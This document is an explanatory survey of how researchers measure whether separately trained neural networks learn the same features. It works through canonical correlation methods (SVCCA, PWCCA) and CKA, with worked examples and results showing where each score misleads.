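# Measuring whether neural networks learn the same features and representations

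## What is compared, and four things "universal" can mean

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps on example data until the network does its task well. Two networks that start with different random weights also end with different ones, so comparing their weights one by one shows nothing of interest. Since about 2015, however, researchers have reported that separately trained networks become alike internally, in that they detect the same things in their inputs or arrange the inputs in much the same way. This idea is usually called universality. The word covers several different claims, so whether universality holds depends a good deal on what one measures, and people often offer evidence for one claim as if it supported another.

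### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by weights and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is a list of numbers called activations, and each position in that list is a neuron. To compare two networks, a researcher runs both on the same inputs and records the activations at one layer of each. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's representation as the matrix R of these activations, with one row for each of N inputs and one column for each of D neurons.

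The rows of two such matrices correspond because the inputs are the same, but the columns don't, because neuron 7 in one network need not be the counterpart of neuron 7 in another. This is true even when two training runs differ only in their seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Harder comparisons are between networks that also differ in size, design or training data.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the update as

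h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where Attn is the attention step, which moves information between tokens, h′ is the stream after that step, and MLP is a block that works on each token separately. Comparisons of language models often take the residual stream after some layer as the representation.

### Features and latents

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve in an image. Researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space, or a weighted combination of neurons, and measure its strength on an input by projecting the activations onto that direction. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing the feature changes the model's behaviour as one would expect from the concept. They describe activations as sums of feature directions, but treat this as a useful approximation with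 known counterexamples.

Single neurons often make poor features. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, one neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling such mixtures apart. It is a small second network, which researchers train on the recorded activations of one layer. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer vector z = σ(W_in h + b_in), where σ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. Its decoder rebuilds the original as W_out z. Training minimises

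‖h − W_out z‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

in which the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the second penalises activity in z, so that only a few entries of z are active on any one input. Each entry is a latent. The matching column of W_out is its decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the rebuilt activation when it is active. Researchers then name a latent by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. A latent therefore depends on two training runs, the model's and the SAE's, and Barez and colleagues warn that the SAE's is sensitive to its own starting weights and settings. When two dictionaries of latents disagree, the two models may still be the same.

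### Where the universality hypothesis comes from

The current form of the hypothesis goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image classifiers. *Zoom In* presents three claims as speculative, and the third is "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. The essay reports curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four classifiers of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects.

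They called this evidence anecdotal, and they saw the main difficulty at once. Earlier work had already found neurons in different networks whose activity correlated strongly. But a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would correlate strongly too, and they are different features. Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to characterise particular features, find those and not mere correlates in many models, and then show that the same weights connect them. (Universality classes in statistical physics are a different idea with its own test: physicists put two materials in one class when the same critical exponents describe both near a phase transition.)

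### Four claims under one word

Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models arrive at the same algorithms, from strong universality, in which their internal representations converge as well. They judge the strong version to have less support. For reading the measurements a finer division is more useful:

1. Shared information: whatever a linear readout can extract from one representation, a linear readout can extract from the other.
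2. Shared geometry: the two networks treat the same inputs as similar to one another.
3. Shared features: individual features of one network have counterparts in the other.
4. Shared use: those counterparts do the same work in producing behaviour.

The definition of shared information needs the word "linear" because the claim is nearly empty if there is no limit on what the reader can compute. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which introduced CKA as a way to compare networks, points out that every layer of a fully invertible network contains all the information in the input, so any two layers would count as equal. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) therefore define two representations as the same or different only relative to what a given family of readers can compute. They also show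 that agreement on a fine-grained task carries over to any coarser one, so two networks that hold the same information about dog breeds also hold the same information about whether there is a dog. Agreement on the coarser task does not guarantee agreement on the finer one, because each network may discard different details that its own task did not require.

### What a similarity score ignores

The columns of two activation matrices do not correspond, so a useful score has to be unaffected by some differences between the matrices. A score is invariant to a change if the change leaves the score the same. Three kinds of change matter most.

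A permutation reorders the neurons. The order is arbitrary, so most scores don't depend on it. A rotation, in a loose sense that includes reflections, replaces R with RQ, where Q is a matrix with QᵀQ = I. It mixes neurons but keeps every distance and angle between inputs. An invertible linear map replaces R with RA, where A is any square matrix that has an inverse. It can stretch some directions and shrink others, so distances and angles can change, but a linear readout can still produce the same outputs by applying the inverse of A first. Permutations are a special case of rotations, which are a special case of invertible linear maps.

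One argument for a score that ignores every invertible map is that the next layer can undo such a map. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies this in two-layer networks with no nonlinear function, whose output is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible Q, changes the hidden activations but leaves the output the same for every input. The inventors of SVCCA, a score that averages linear correlations between representations, made a similar argument. Critics replied, as Klabunde and colleagues recount, that ignoring these maps makes all full-rank representations count as equivalent when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, and that such maps affect training.

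A nonlinear function removes much of this freedom. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the next layer can in general undo a reordering of the neurons or a positive rescaling of each, but not a rotation applied before the ReLU. No nonlinear function acts separately on each coordinate of the residual stream, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights to match gives a model that computes the same thing.

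A small example shows what is at stake. Take a layer with two independent neurons, a and b, each with mean 0 and variance 1 over the inputs. Copy the layer and rotate the copy by 45 degrees, so that its neurons are

a′ = (a + b)/√2 and b′ = (b − a)/√2.

The correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71, both between a and a′ and between b and b′, and no other pairing does better. A score that matches neurons one to one is therefore about 0.71, even though the two layers have exactly the same content. CKA, which measures how closely two networks match in which inputs they represent as similar, equals 1 because the rotation doesn't change the distances between inputs. Canonical correlation, the correlation between the best-matched weighted sums of neurons, also equals 1, because (a′ − b′)/√2 is exactly a and (a′ + b′)/√2 is exactly b. A linear stitch, a small trained layer that converts the copy's activations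 for use by the rest of the original network, can do this perfectly with the same two formulas.

The gap grows with more neurons. If a rotation spreads each of 1,024 such neurons evenly over 1,024 new ones, the correlation between any old neuron and any new one has size 1/32, about 0.03, while CKA and canonical correlation stay at 1. Both results are valid, under different definitions of a feature. The rotated copy still has a direction for each original neuron, so it keeps the features if features are directions. It has lost them if the neurons themselves are the features, as they may be where a ReLU acts on them.

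### Which claims imply which

Shared geometry implies shared information when the match is exact. If two networks agree on all pairwise similarities (inner products, up to one overall scale), then one representation is a rotation of the other, and a linear readout can absorb a rotation. A near match doesn't guarantee shared information. Linear CKA resembles a canonical correlation that weights each direction by the variance it explains, so the score barely drops if one network lacks a property that the other encodes in a low-variance direction. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) proves that CKA and canonical correlation measure how well the best linear readouts of two systems agree on average over a range of tasks. This average can be high even when the readouts disagree on a particular task.

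The converse is false, because networks can share both information and features without sharing geometry. For example, one network could multiply only neuron a from the earlier example by ten, and another only neuron b. Both networks would allow the same linear readouts, and each neuron would have a perfectly correlated counterpart in the other network. But the linear CKA between them would be about 0.02, because inputs that are far apart in one network can be close together in the other. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, showing that pairs of networks can compute the same function and meet the paper's exact condition for weak alignment while their linear CKA tends to zero.

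Networks that share a complete set of features also share the same information, at least for features that a linear readout can separate from the rest. Sharing only some features doesn't guarantee this, so finding curve detectors in four classifiers doesn't show what else the four have in common.

Shared geometry also doesn't determine which neurons or pathways a network relies on. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and gave some of them an extra objective that pushed neurons to specialise in single digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. Over 20 seeds, the CKA between specialised and ordinary networks was 0.976, the same as among ordinary networks. Yet the specialised networks relied on more class-specific pathways, and their accuracy on heavily blurred digits was lower, at 28%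 against 32%. A change of axes, as in the 45-degree example, could explain the sharper tuning but not the different answers on blurred images. Because the extra objective forced this difference, the experiment shows that CKA can miss it, but not how often ordinary training produces it.

Shared use of a feature requires that both networks have the feature, but both can have it without using it in the same way. The simplest example is a construction from Braun and colleagues, which adds a neuron with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. The network now represents another property of its inputs, and a probe (a simple classifier that reads a property from activations) would find it, but nothing downstream depends on it.

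Networks that give the same answers can still work differently inside. Braun and colleagues altered a trained digit classifier with 1,024 hidden neurons until its hidden activations for 1,024 images, laid out as a picture, resembled two elephants. Its predicted labels stayed the same on the whole training set. It is safer to infer different representations from different behaviour. Klabunde and colleagues note that when two networks behave differently, their representations must also differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the difference.

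### Why expect universality, and who would use it

If networks can behave the same way with very different representations, something other than behaviour must make their representations converge. Braun and colleagues find that in their linear networks, the solutions most robust to noise in the weights all share one geometry, which is determined by the training data. Robustness to noisy inputs and good performance on new data don't have this effect. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give broader reasons to expect convergence. Different architectures reach similar performance on the same tasks, images and text have statistical regularities that any successful learner must exploit, and by several measures representations grow more alike as models get larger and better, a trend behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They also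 concede that the apparent convergence depends heavily on the choice of similarity score, and they list as an open problem the sense in which large models learn similar representations.

Universality would save work for people who audit AI models, because working out what one model's features mean takes a great deal of labour and new models keep arriving. Olah and colleagues imagined that, in the best case, a periodic table of visual features would serve for every model. In the worst case, researchers would have to pick a few important models and hope that these stopped changing. The kind of universality an auditor needs depends on the job. Shared information about one property may be enough to detect a warning sign in a new model's activations, but predicting what the model will do when someone suppresses a feature requires shared use.

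## SVCCA and other canonical correlation measures

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which the statistician Harold Hotelling published in 1936, comes closest to measuring whether two networks share information. It finds weighted sums of neurons in one network that rise and fall together with weighted sums of neurons in the other. SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA are later versions that give less influence to directions in which activations barely vary.

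### How CCA works

Take two representations of the same N inputs, R with D neurons and R′ with D′ neurons, where D is the smaller width. First subtract each neuron's mean, so that every column averages zero. A list of weights w, one per neuron, then turns R into a single number per input, Rw, and a list w′ does the same for R′. CCA picks the two lists that make these numbers correlate as strongly as possible:

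ρ₁ = max corr(Rw, R′w′), over all w and w′.

The next pair of lists maximises the correlation again, but the new sums must be uncorrelated with the earlier sums from the same network. After D rounds there are D canonical correlations, each between 0 and 1 and none larger than the one before. The usual score is their mean:

CCA(R, R′) = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_D) / D.

Suppose a, b and c are independent signals with variance 1. One layer has the neurons a and b, and the other has a + c and a − c. No neuron in one layer matches a neuron in the other perfectly, but half the sum of the second layer's neurons equals a, so ρ₁ = 1. The remaining signals, b in one layer and c in the other, are uncorrelated, so ρ₂ = 0 and the score is 0.5.

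In practice, a single matrix calculation gives all the pairs. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) treats each neuron as a vector of its N responses and each layer as the subspace those vectors span. Let the columns of Q be perpendicular unit vectors spanning the first layer's subspace, and let Q′ do the same for the second. The canonical correlations are then the singular values of QᵀQ′, which measure how closely the two subspaces line up. Applying an invertible linear map A to a layer doesn't change these correlations, because replacing R with RA changes the neurons but not the subspace they span.

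### What SVCCA and projection weighting add

Plain CCA gives a direction that carries almost no variance the same vote as one that dominates the layer. Raghu and colleagues argued that many low-variance directions in trained networks are mostly noise, and removed them first. Their tool was the singular value decomposition, which writes the centred matrix as R = USVᵀ. The columns of U are uncorrelated patterns of response over the inputs, and the singular values on the diagonal of S give the strength of each pattern. SVCCA keeps the strongest patterns until they account for a set share of the total, usually 99%, does the same for R′, and runs CCA on what is left:

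SVCCA(R, R′) = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_k) / k,

where k is the smaller of the two numbers of patterns kept.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, kept all the directions but weighted them. Let h_i be the i-th canonical sum for the first network, scaled to length 1, and let x_j be the responses of that network's neuron j. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is

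PWCCA(R, R′) = Σ_i α_i ρ_i / Σ_i α_i, with α_i = Σ_j |⟨h_i, x_j⟩|,

so a direction counts for more when it accounts for more of the neurons' activity. In the example above, let the first layer's neurons be 3a and b instead of a and b. CCA is still 0.5, but the weights are now in the ratio 3 to 1 and PWCCA is 0.75. With weights from the second layer, where a and c are equally strong, PWCCA is 0.5. The score therefore depends on which network comes first. It can also change when someone rotates the neurons, because α_i adds up absolute values neuron by neuron.

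Morcos and colleagues distrusted the plain mean because, during training, many canonical correlations between a layer and its own final state kept changing long after the network's accuracy had levelled off. They also built an artificial test with 200 neurons and 2,000 inputs, in which two layers shared some strong signals and their remaining dimensions contained weaker, unrelated noise. As the number of shared signals fell, the plain mean dropped steeply, SVCCA dropped less, and PWCCA stayed nearly level. Staying level is a success only if the weak directions are noise, as they were by construction in this test.

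### What the early studies found across seeds

Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to argue that networks trained from different seeds share more than comparing individual neurons would show. In two small networks trained on a toy regression task, the most active neurons had quite different response patterns, but the leading pairs of SVCCA directions were almost identical apart from sign. Results were more mixed for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, two networks trained from different seeds had similar representations in the first and last layers but differed in the middle layers.

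The same study also tested whether the shared directions were useful to the network. The researchers took a layer of 512 neurons and restricted its output to the 25 leading directions that SVCCA had found by comparing two seeds. Without retraining, accuracy was nearly the same as with the full layer. Matching that accuracy with individual neurons, chosen either at random or by highest activation, took far more than 25.

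Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to compare groups of five CIFAR-10 networks. One group learned the true labels, and another learned a fixed set of random labels, which it could only memorise. Early layers were equally similar in both groups. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels were more similar to each other than the memorising networks were, and two memorising networks were no more similar than a memorising network and one trained on true labels. Even the networks trained on true labels were far from matching in their later layers, which Morcos and colleagues took as a sign that these networks had found quite diverse solutions.

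Wider networks were more alike than narrow ones. Across pairs of networks, the correlation between test accuracy and PWCCA distance (1 minus the score) was −0.96, and the paper suggested that similarity might predict accuracy without a validation set. But width varied across these networks and may have driven both similarity and accuracy. In a larger set of 200 networks that differed in seed and learning rate (the size of the training steps), the results fell into five clusters that followed the learning rate. On this measure, then, changing only the seed gives a narrower comparison than changing other training settings too.

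### When width reaches the number of inputs

Kornblith and colleagues proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a score with CCA's invariance cannot distinguish between representations when layers are too wide for the data. If two representations of N inputs both have rank N, meaning that their activations span all N available dimensions, any such score gives the same value when each is compared with any third representation.

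Three inputs are enough to see why. Suppose two networks, each with three neurons, represent a cat, a dog and a truck as follows:

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0.1, 0) |
| Truck | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 10) |

Network A places the cat, the dog and the truck equally far apart, while network B places the cat and the dog very close together and the truck about a hundred times further away. CCA still scores the two representations as a perfect match, because they differ only by an invertible linear map. A's matrix is the identity, so multiplying it by B's matrix, which has an inverse, gives B's matrix. The score is still 1 if someone swaps the cat and truck rows in B, which pairs A's cat with B's truck and A's truck with B's cat. Extra neurons don't help, because they only add more ways to fit the same three points.

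Subtracting the means makes things slightly worse. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) notes that the rank of a centred matrix is at most N − 1. With three inputs, the centred activations lie in a plane, which two neurons span unless the three inputs lie on a line. Projection weighting doesn't help, because any weighted average of ones is one. SVCCA can score below 1 only when its first step discards something that matters. Here, with a 99% cut-off, it keeps both of A's directions and one of B's, and the score is still 1.

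The problem arises in practice because some convolutional layers have more activations per image than there are images in the training set. Raghu and colleagues avoided this for matching layers by treating each position in the image as a separate data point, which leaves one column per filter. A tutorial by the inventors (copied on notebook.community as *Introduction*) recommends five to ten times as many inputs as neurons. Even with twenty times as many, some agreement occurs by chance. Two sets of 500 columns of random numbers had a mean canonical correlation of 0.19 with 10,000 inputs. A raw CCA score therefore needs a baseline for the same width and number of inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) builds one by shuffling the inputs.

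Kornblith and colleagues also objected that CCA ignores how much variance each direction has, a problem that more data doesn't fix. Networks trained from different seeds develop similar high-variance directions, but CCA gives the same score to two networks that agree only in their highest-variance directions as to two that agree only in their lowest-variance ones.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the scores on ten convolutional networks that differed only in seed. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one in the same position. The match was correct 1.4% of the time with mean CCA, 9.9% with SVCCA, 11.1% with PWCCA and 99.3% with linear CKA. Guessing would be correct roughly 10% of the time. Some of the disagreement that earlier studies reported between middle layers may therefore have come from the score rather than the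 networks.

CCA's failure on the convolutional networks didn't carry over to transformers. With 75,804 tokens as inputs to ten translation models, mean CCA identified the right layer in 85% to 95% of cases, depending on where in the layer the researchers took the activations. The layers all had the same width, and the number of tokens far exceeded that width.

### How the cut-off changes the answer

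SVCCA's score depends on its cut-off, as in the earlier pair of networks where one multiplied neuron a by ten and the other multiplied neuron b by ten. CCA between them is 1, because each neuron has a perfect counterpart. In the first network, a has variance 100 and b has variance 1, so a explains 100/101 of the variance, just over 99%. SVCCA with a 99% cut-off therefore keeps only a from the first network and, by the same calculation, only b from the second. The two are independent, so the score is 0. Raising the cut-off to 99.5% keeps both neurons in each network, and the score becomes 1.

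Even the 99% threshold is ambiguous, because variance is proportional to the square of the singular value, but the formula in the appendix of Raghu and colleagues' paper adds up the unsquared singular values. By that formula, neuron a accounts for only 10/11 of the total, or 91%, so SVCCA keeps both neurons and the score is 1. Two researchers could therefore report opposite results for the same networks and both call their method SVCCA at 99%.

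In real networks a stricter cut often raises the score, because the strong directions tend to agree better than the weak ones. The inventors' tutorial compares the second hidden layers of two networks trained separately on handwritten digits, with 500 neurons each and 10,000 test images:

| Summary of the same two layers | Trained networks | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 500 canonical correlations | 0.41 | 0.19 |
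| SVCCA, keeping 20 directions | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| PWCCA | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Mean of the 20 highest canonical correlations | 0.96 | 0.41 |

The score in the last row is high partly because the method selects the best matches after searching all 500 dimensions. Even random numbers score 0.41 this way. SVCCA chooses its 20 directions by variance, before any comparison with the other network. The tutorial describes both SVCCA and PWCCA as heuristics and warns that small-variance directions may carry signal in some networks. Kornblith and colleagues tried a range of cut-offs on their convolutional networks and found none that revealed the order of the layers. *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (2020), which used SVCCA to pair neurons, also found its results sensitive to the number of directions kept.

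Researchers still use SVCCA, though according to *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), CKA has largely replaced it for comparing networks with different starting weights. Papers compute SVCCA in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) sums Fisher z-transformed correlations instead of averaging the correlations. The transformed value grows without limit as a correlation approaches 1, so near-perfect pairs count for much more. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) applies SVCCA to the weights of sparse autoencoders instead of to activations.

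### What a high score shows

When there are many more inputs than neurons, a high CCA score is good evidence of shared information. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) states that, for two layers of equal width, the mean canonical correlation is 1 if and only if the representations are linearly related. A high SVCCA score is evidence of shared information only in the directions SVCCA kept, and it may have discarded a rare property that an auditor cares about along with the last 1% of the variance.

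When two layers have different widths, perfect canonical correlations show only that the larger layer contains the smaller one. Raghu and colleagues describe a 50-dimensional layer and a 200-dimensional layer that contains the same 50 dimensions plus 150 others. All 50 canonical correlations are 1, whether the other 150 dimensions are noise or useful information, even though the smaller layer doesn't contain the larger one.

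A score below 1 is harder to interpret because different sets of correlations can have the same mean. A mean of 0.8 could come from 80% of the directions matching perfectly and the rest not at all, or from every direction correlating at 0.8, in which case each canonical sum predicts only 64% of its partner's variance. A probe might transfer perfectly in one case and be mediocre in the other. The full list of correlations distinguishes the two cases.

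A high score also does not mean that individual features match. The rotated layer from the previous section scores 1 although none of its neurons has a close counterpart. The canonical pairs need not be the shared features either, because when several correlations are equal, rotating those directions together in both networks gives another set of pairs that is just as good. If two layers are identical, all the correlations are 1, and CCA cannot distinguish the true features from any other set of uncorrelated directions spanning the same space.

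CCA compares activations and doesn't measure how later layers use them, so it can't show whether the shared directions affect the output. The experiment with 25 directions is better evidence of this than any similarity score, because the researchers changed the network and measured its accuracy. The leading shared directions were enough for that classifier to do its task. But the experiment removed 487 directions at once, so it doesn't show what any single shared direction does, or whether it does the same thing in both networks.

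## CKA, and how a few dimensions can decide it

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two networks share geometry, meaning that they represent the same inputs as similar to one another. It became the usual score for comparing networks after 2019. Unlike canonical correlation, it gives more weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. The weighting is so steep that one or two directions determine almost the whole score in some networks, including many large language models.

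### From two similarity matrices to one score

R and R′ are two networks' representations of the same N inputs, with each neuron's mean subtracted. The matrix K = RRᵀ contains the dot product of the activation vectors for each pair of inputs, which is large when both vectors are long and point the same way. The matrix K′ = R′R′ᵀ does the same for the other network. Both matrices are N by N, however wide the networks are, and their entries refer to the same pairs of inputs, so they can be compared without matching neurons. Neuroscientists had long compared brain areas, people and species in this way.

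To compare the matrices, multiply each entry of K by the matching entry of K′ and add up the products. As *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* points out, the total has a second reading:

Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ K′ᵢⱼ = ‖R′ᵀR‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The left side compares pairs of inputs. The right side takes every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other, and adds up their squared dot products over the inputs. This total grows with the size of the activations, so linear CKA divides it by what each network scores against itself:

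CKA(R, R′) = ‖R′ᵀR‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ ‖R′ᵀR′‖).

The result is the cosine of the angle between the two similarity matrices, each treated as a long list of numbers, and it lies between 0 and 1. Rotating a representation or multiplying all of it by one number doesn't change the score, but stretching some directions more than others does. Statisticians already knew this quantity as the RV coefficient. The "linear" in the name means that the similarity function, or kernel, is the dot product, though there are other choices.

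CCA gives a perfect score to the previous section's two networks representing a cat, a dog and a truck, but CKA between them is 0.71. After centring, each input in network A has similarity 2/3 with itself and −1/3 with each of the others. In network B, the cat and the dog have similarity 11.2 with each other and −22.4 with the truck, and the truck has similarity 44.9 with itself. Swapping the cat and truck rows in a copy of B leaves CCA between the copy and the original at 1, but lowers CKA to 0.25.

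### How variance enters the score

Writing the score in principal components, the response patterns that the singular value decomposition finds, shows what drives it. Let uᵢ be the i-th pattern in the first network, scaled to length 1, and λᵢ its variance, and let u′ⱼ and λ′ⱼ be the same for the second network. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ λ′ⱼ ⟨uᵢ, u′ⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ λ′ⱼ²).

The term ⟨uᵢ, u′ⱼ⟩² measures how well two patterns agree, and its weight is the product of their variances. Dropping the weights and dividing by the number of components instead gives the mean squared canonical correlation. CKA and CCA therefore use the same agreement terms but weight them differently.

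A pattern that both networks share, with variance λ in each, contributes λ² to the top of the fraction. Suppose that each network has 100 independent dimensions, one with variance 100 and 99 with variance 1. Suppose also that there are enough inputs for unrelated dimensions to have correlations close to zero (with few inputs, chance alone raises the score). If the networks share only the large dimension, CKA is

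100² / (100² + 99 × 1²) = 10,000 / 10,099 ≈ 0.99.

If they share all 99 small dimensions and not the large one, CKA is 99 / 10,099, or about 0.01.

| What the two networks share | Share of the variance | Mean canonical correlation | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one large dimension | 50% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| The 99 small dimensions | 50% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Half the variance is unrelated in both cases, yet the two scores lead to opposite conclusions. A score of 0.99 alone cannot distinguish these networks from a pair that agrees on nearly everything. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which uses linear CKA to compare language models trained on artificial grammars, makes the related point that the score summarises a whole representation and does not identify which features two models share.

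Some real layers have variance even more concentrated than in this example. As one component's share of the variance approaches 100% in both networks, CKA approaches the squared cosine between the two leading patterns, and the other dimensions stop affecting it.

### The test that made CKA popular

CKA is popular because it was almost always right in the layer-matching test described in the previous section, where the scores based on CCA were at best slightly better than guessing. Kornblith and colleagues also tried linear regression, which predicts one layer's neurons from the other's and was right 45.4% of the time. Without the division by each network's self-similarity, CKA was right only 22.2% of the time.

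They then compared networks of different designs. When they made a network deeper, the new layers appeared, by CKA, to fit between the old ones. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, had similar early layers but different later ones. Wider networks were more alike across seeds, as Morcos and colleagues had found with projection-weighted CCA.

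To pass the layer-matching test, a score has to respond to differences between layers and ignore differences between seeds. High-variance directions work well for this, but passing doesn't show that two seeds agree on everything in a layer. Kornblith and colleagues found that their networks shared mainly the largest components. In the 64-unit last hidden layer, the shared part had about ten dimensions, roughly one for each class in CIFAR-10.

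CKA can also be high between networks that have learned very different things. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with one that had memorised random labels and one that was untrained. CKA was fairly high in the early layers, even though the filters there looked drastically different and linear probes showed that their outputs were not equally useful for classification. Kornblith and colleagues had reported much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks, so the effect probably depends on the layer and the design.

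### A few images can make many layers look alike

When researchers compute CKA between all pairs of layers inside one large image classifier, they often find a long block of consecutive layers that look nearly identical. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced these blocks to a small number of images, so the high similarity may not mean that the layers change the representation very little.

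The researchers studied ResNets, a family of deep convolutional networks, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of medical tissue scans. Inside a block, all the layers shared a first principal component that explained most of the variance. When the researchers projected each test image onto this component, most images had small values, but a few were orders of magnitude above the median. These dominant images looked alike. They had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its seed. Plain blue pictures activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did, while plain white pictures had much less effect. The second network showed the reverse pattern.

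The researchers then removed the most dominant 10% of the images and recomputed CKA without changing the networks. The blocks disappeared in all three training runs of a 164-layer ResNet. In one run, removing 1% was enough. The original maps had mostly reflected how the layers responded to a background colour.

The dominant images that make block layers highly similar within a network also make them very different from the block layers of a network trained from another seed, because each seed has its own dominant images. A low CKA between two such networks may mean little more than that one responds strongly to blue and the other to white.

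Nguyen and colleagues also removed the blocks by changing the training, adding a penalty whenever the first principal component held more than 20% of a layer's variance. Accuracy did not drop, and representations became more similar across seeds. They warn that the penalty may affect networks in other ways, and that their results concern large networks trained on fairly small datasets.

### What CKA misses in BERT

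The dominant images show that CKA can give too much weight to a small part of the data. A test on BERT, an early transformer for language, shows how much of a representation CKA can leave out. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, took a layer's representation and deleted its principal components, starting with the smallest. At each step they measured the distance between the reduced representation and the original. They also trained a linear probe to classify film reviews as positive or negative, to see how the deletions affected its accuracy.

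A distance needs a yardstick, and they used the average distance between the same layer in networks trained from different seeds. They counted damage as detectable once it exceeded this distance. Besides CKA and projection-weighted CCA they tested the Procrustes distance, which is what remains between two representations after one has rotated one of them onto the other as closely as possible. For BERT's last layer, where the probe started at 80% accuracy and guessing gives 50%, the results were:

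| Score | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

A representation that had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing still had as high a CKA similarity to the original as a representation from another seed.

Sensitivity to small components also has a drawback, because it can make differences between seeds look larger than differences between layers. By projection-weighted CCA, the seventh layers of two BERT models that differed only in seed were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own network. By CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than the seventh layer was to layers four and ten of its own network. The Procrustes distance fell in between, with the distance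 between layers exceeding the distance between seeds once the layers were four or five apart.

Ding and colleagues also ran a test that does not assume differences between seeds are unimportant. Within sets of models, they checked whether a representation's distance from that of the most accurate model tracked the difference in accuracy. When the representations differed in seed and in how many components had been removed, the rank correlation with film-review accuracy was 0.75 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.87 for projection-weighted CCA. When they differed in seed and depth, CKA had the highest correlation at 0.91, compared with 0.89 for Procrustes and 0.83 for projection-weighted CCA.

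Another set contained 100 models that started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. All learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and did about equally well on ordinary examples. On examples designed to catch models that rely on shared words, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Distances computed on ordinary sentences partly predicted these differences, with correlations of 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA. So some of the differences between seeds that CKA ignores do affect behaviour. In a harder set, where the pretraining seed also varied, no score had a correlation above 0.25.

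### Moving part of the data

Davari and colleagues proved how far CKA can fall under a change that a later layer could simply ignore. Start with a centred representation and make a copy. In the copy, leave a fraction ρ of the inputs where they are, with ρ at most one half, and move all the others a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] · (‖m‖² / E‖x‖²) · √d.

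Here m is the average activation vector of the inputs that stayed, and E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the original vectors. The last factor uses d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², an estimate of how many dimensions the data effectively occupy. In the example with 100 dimensions, d is only 3.9 because one dimension holds half the variance. The move does not affect a later layer if that layer's incoming weights are at right angles to the move's direction.

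The theorem covers the case of one outlier, where ρ is 1/N. Only relative positions matter after centring, so moving all inputs but one is equivalent to moving that one the other way. With 10,000 inputs, d = 3.9 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the mean, the limit is about 0.0002, even though the other 9,999 inputs are in the same place in both representations.

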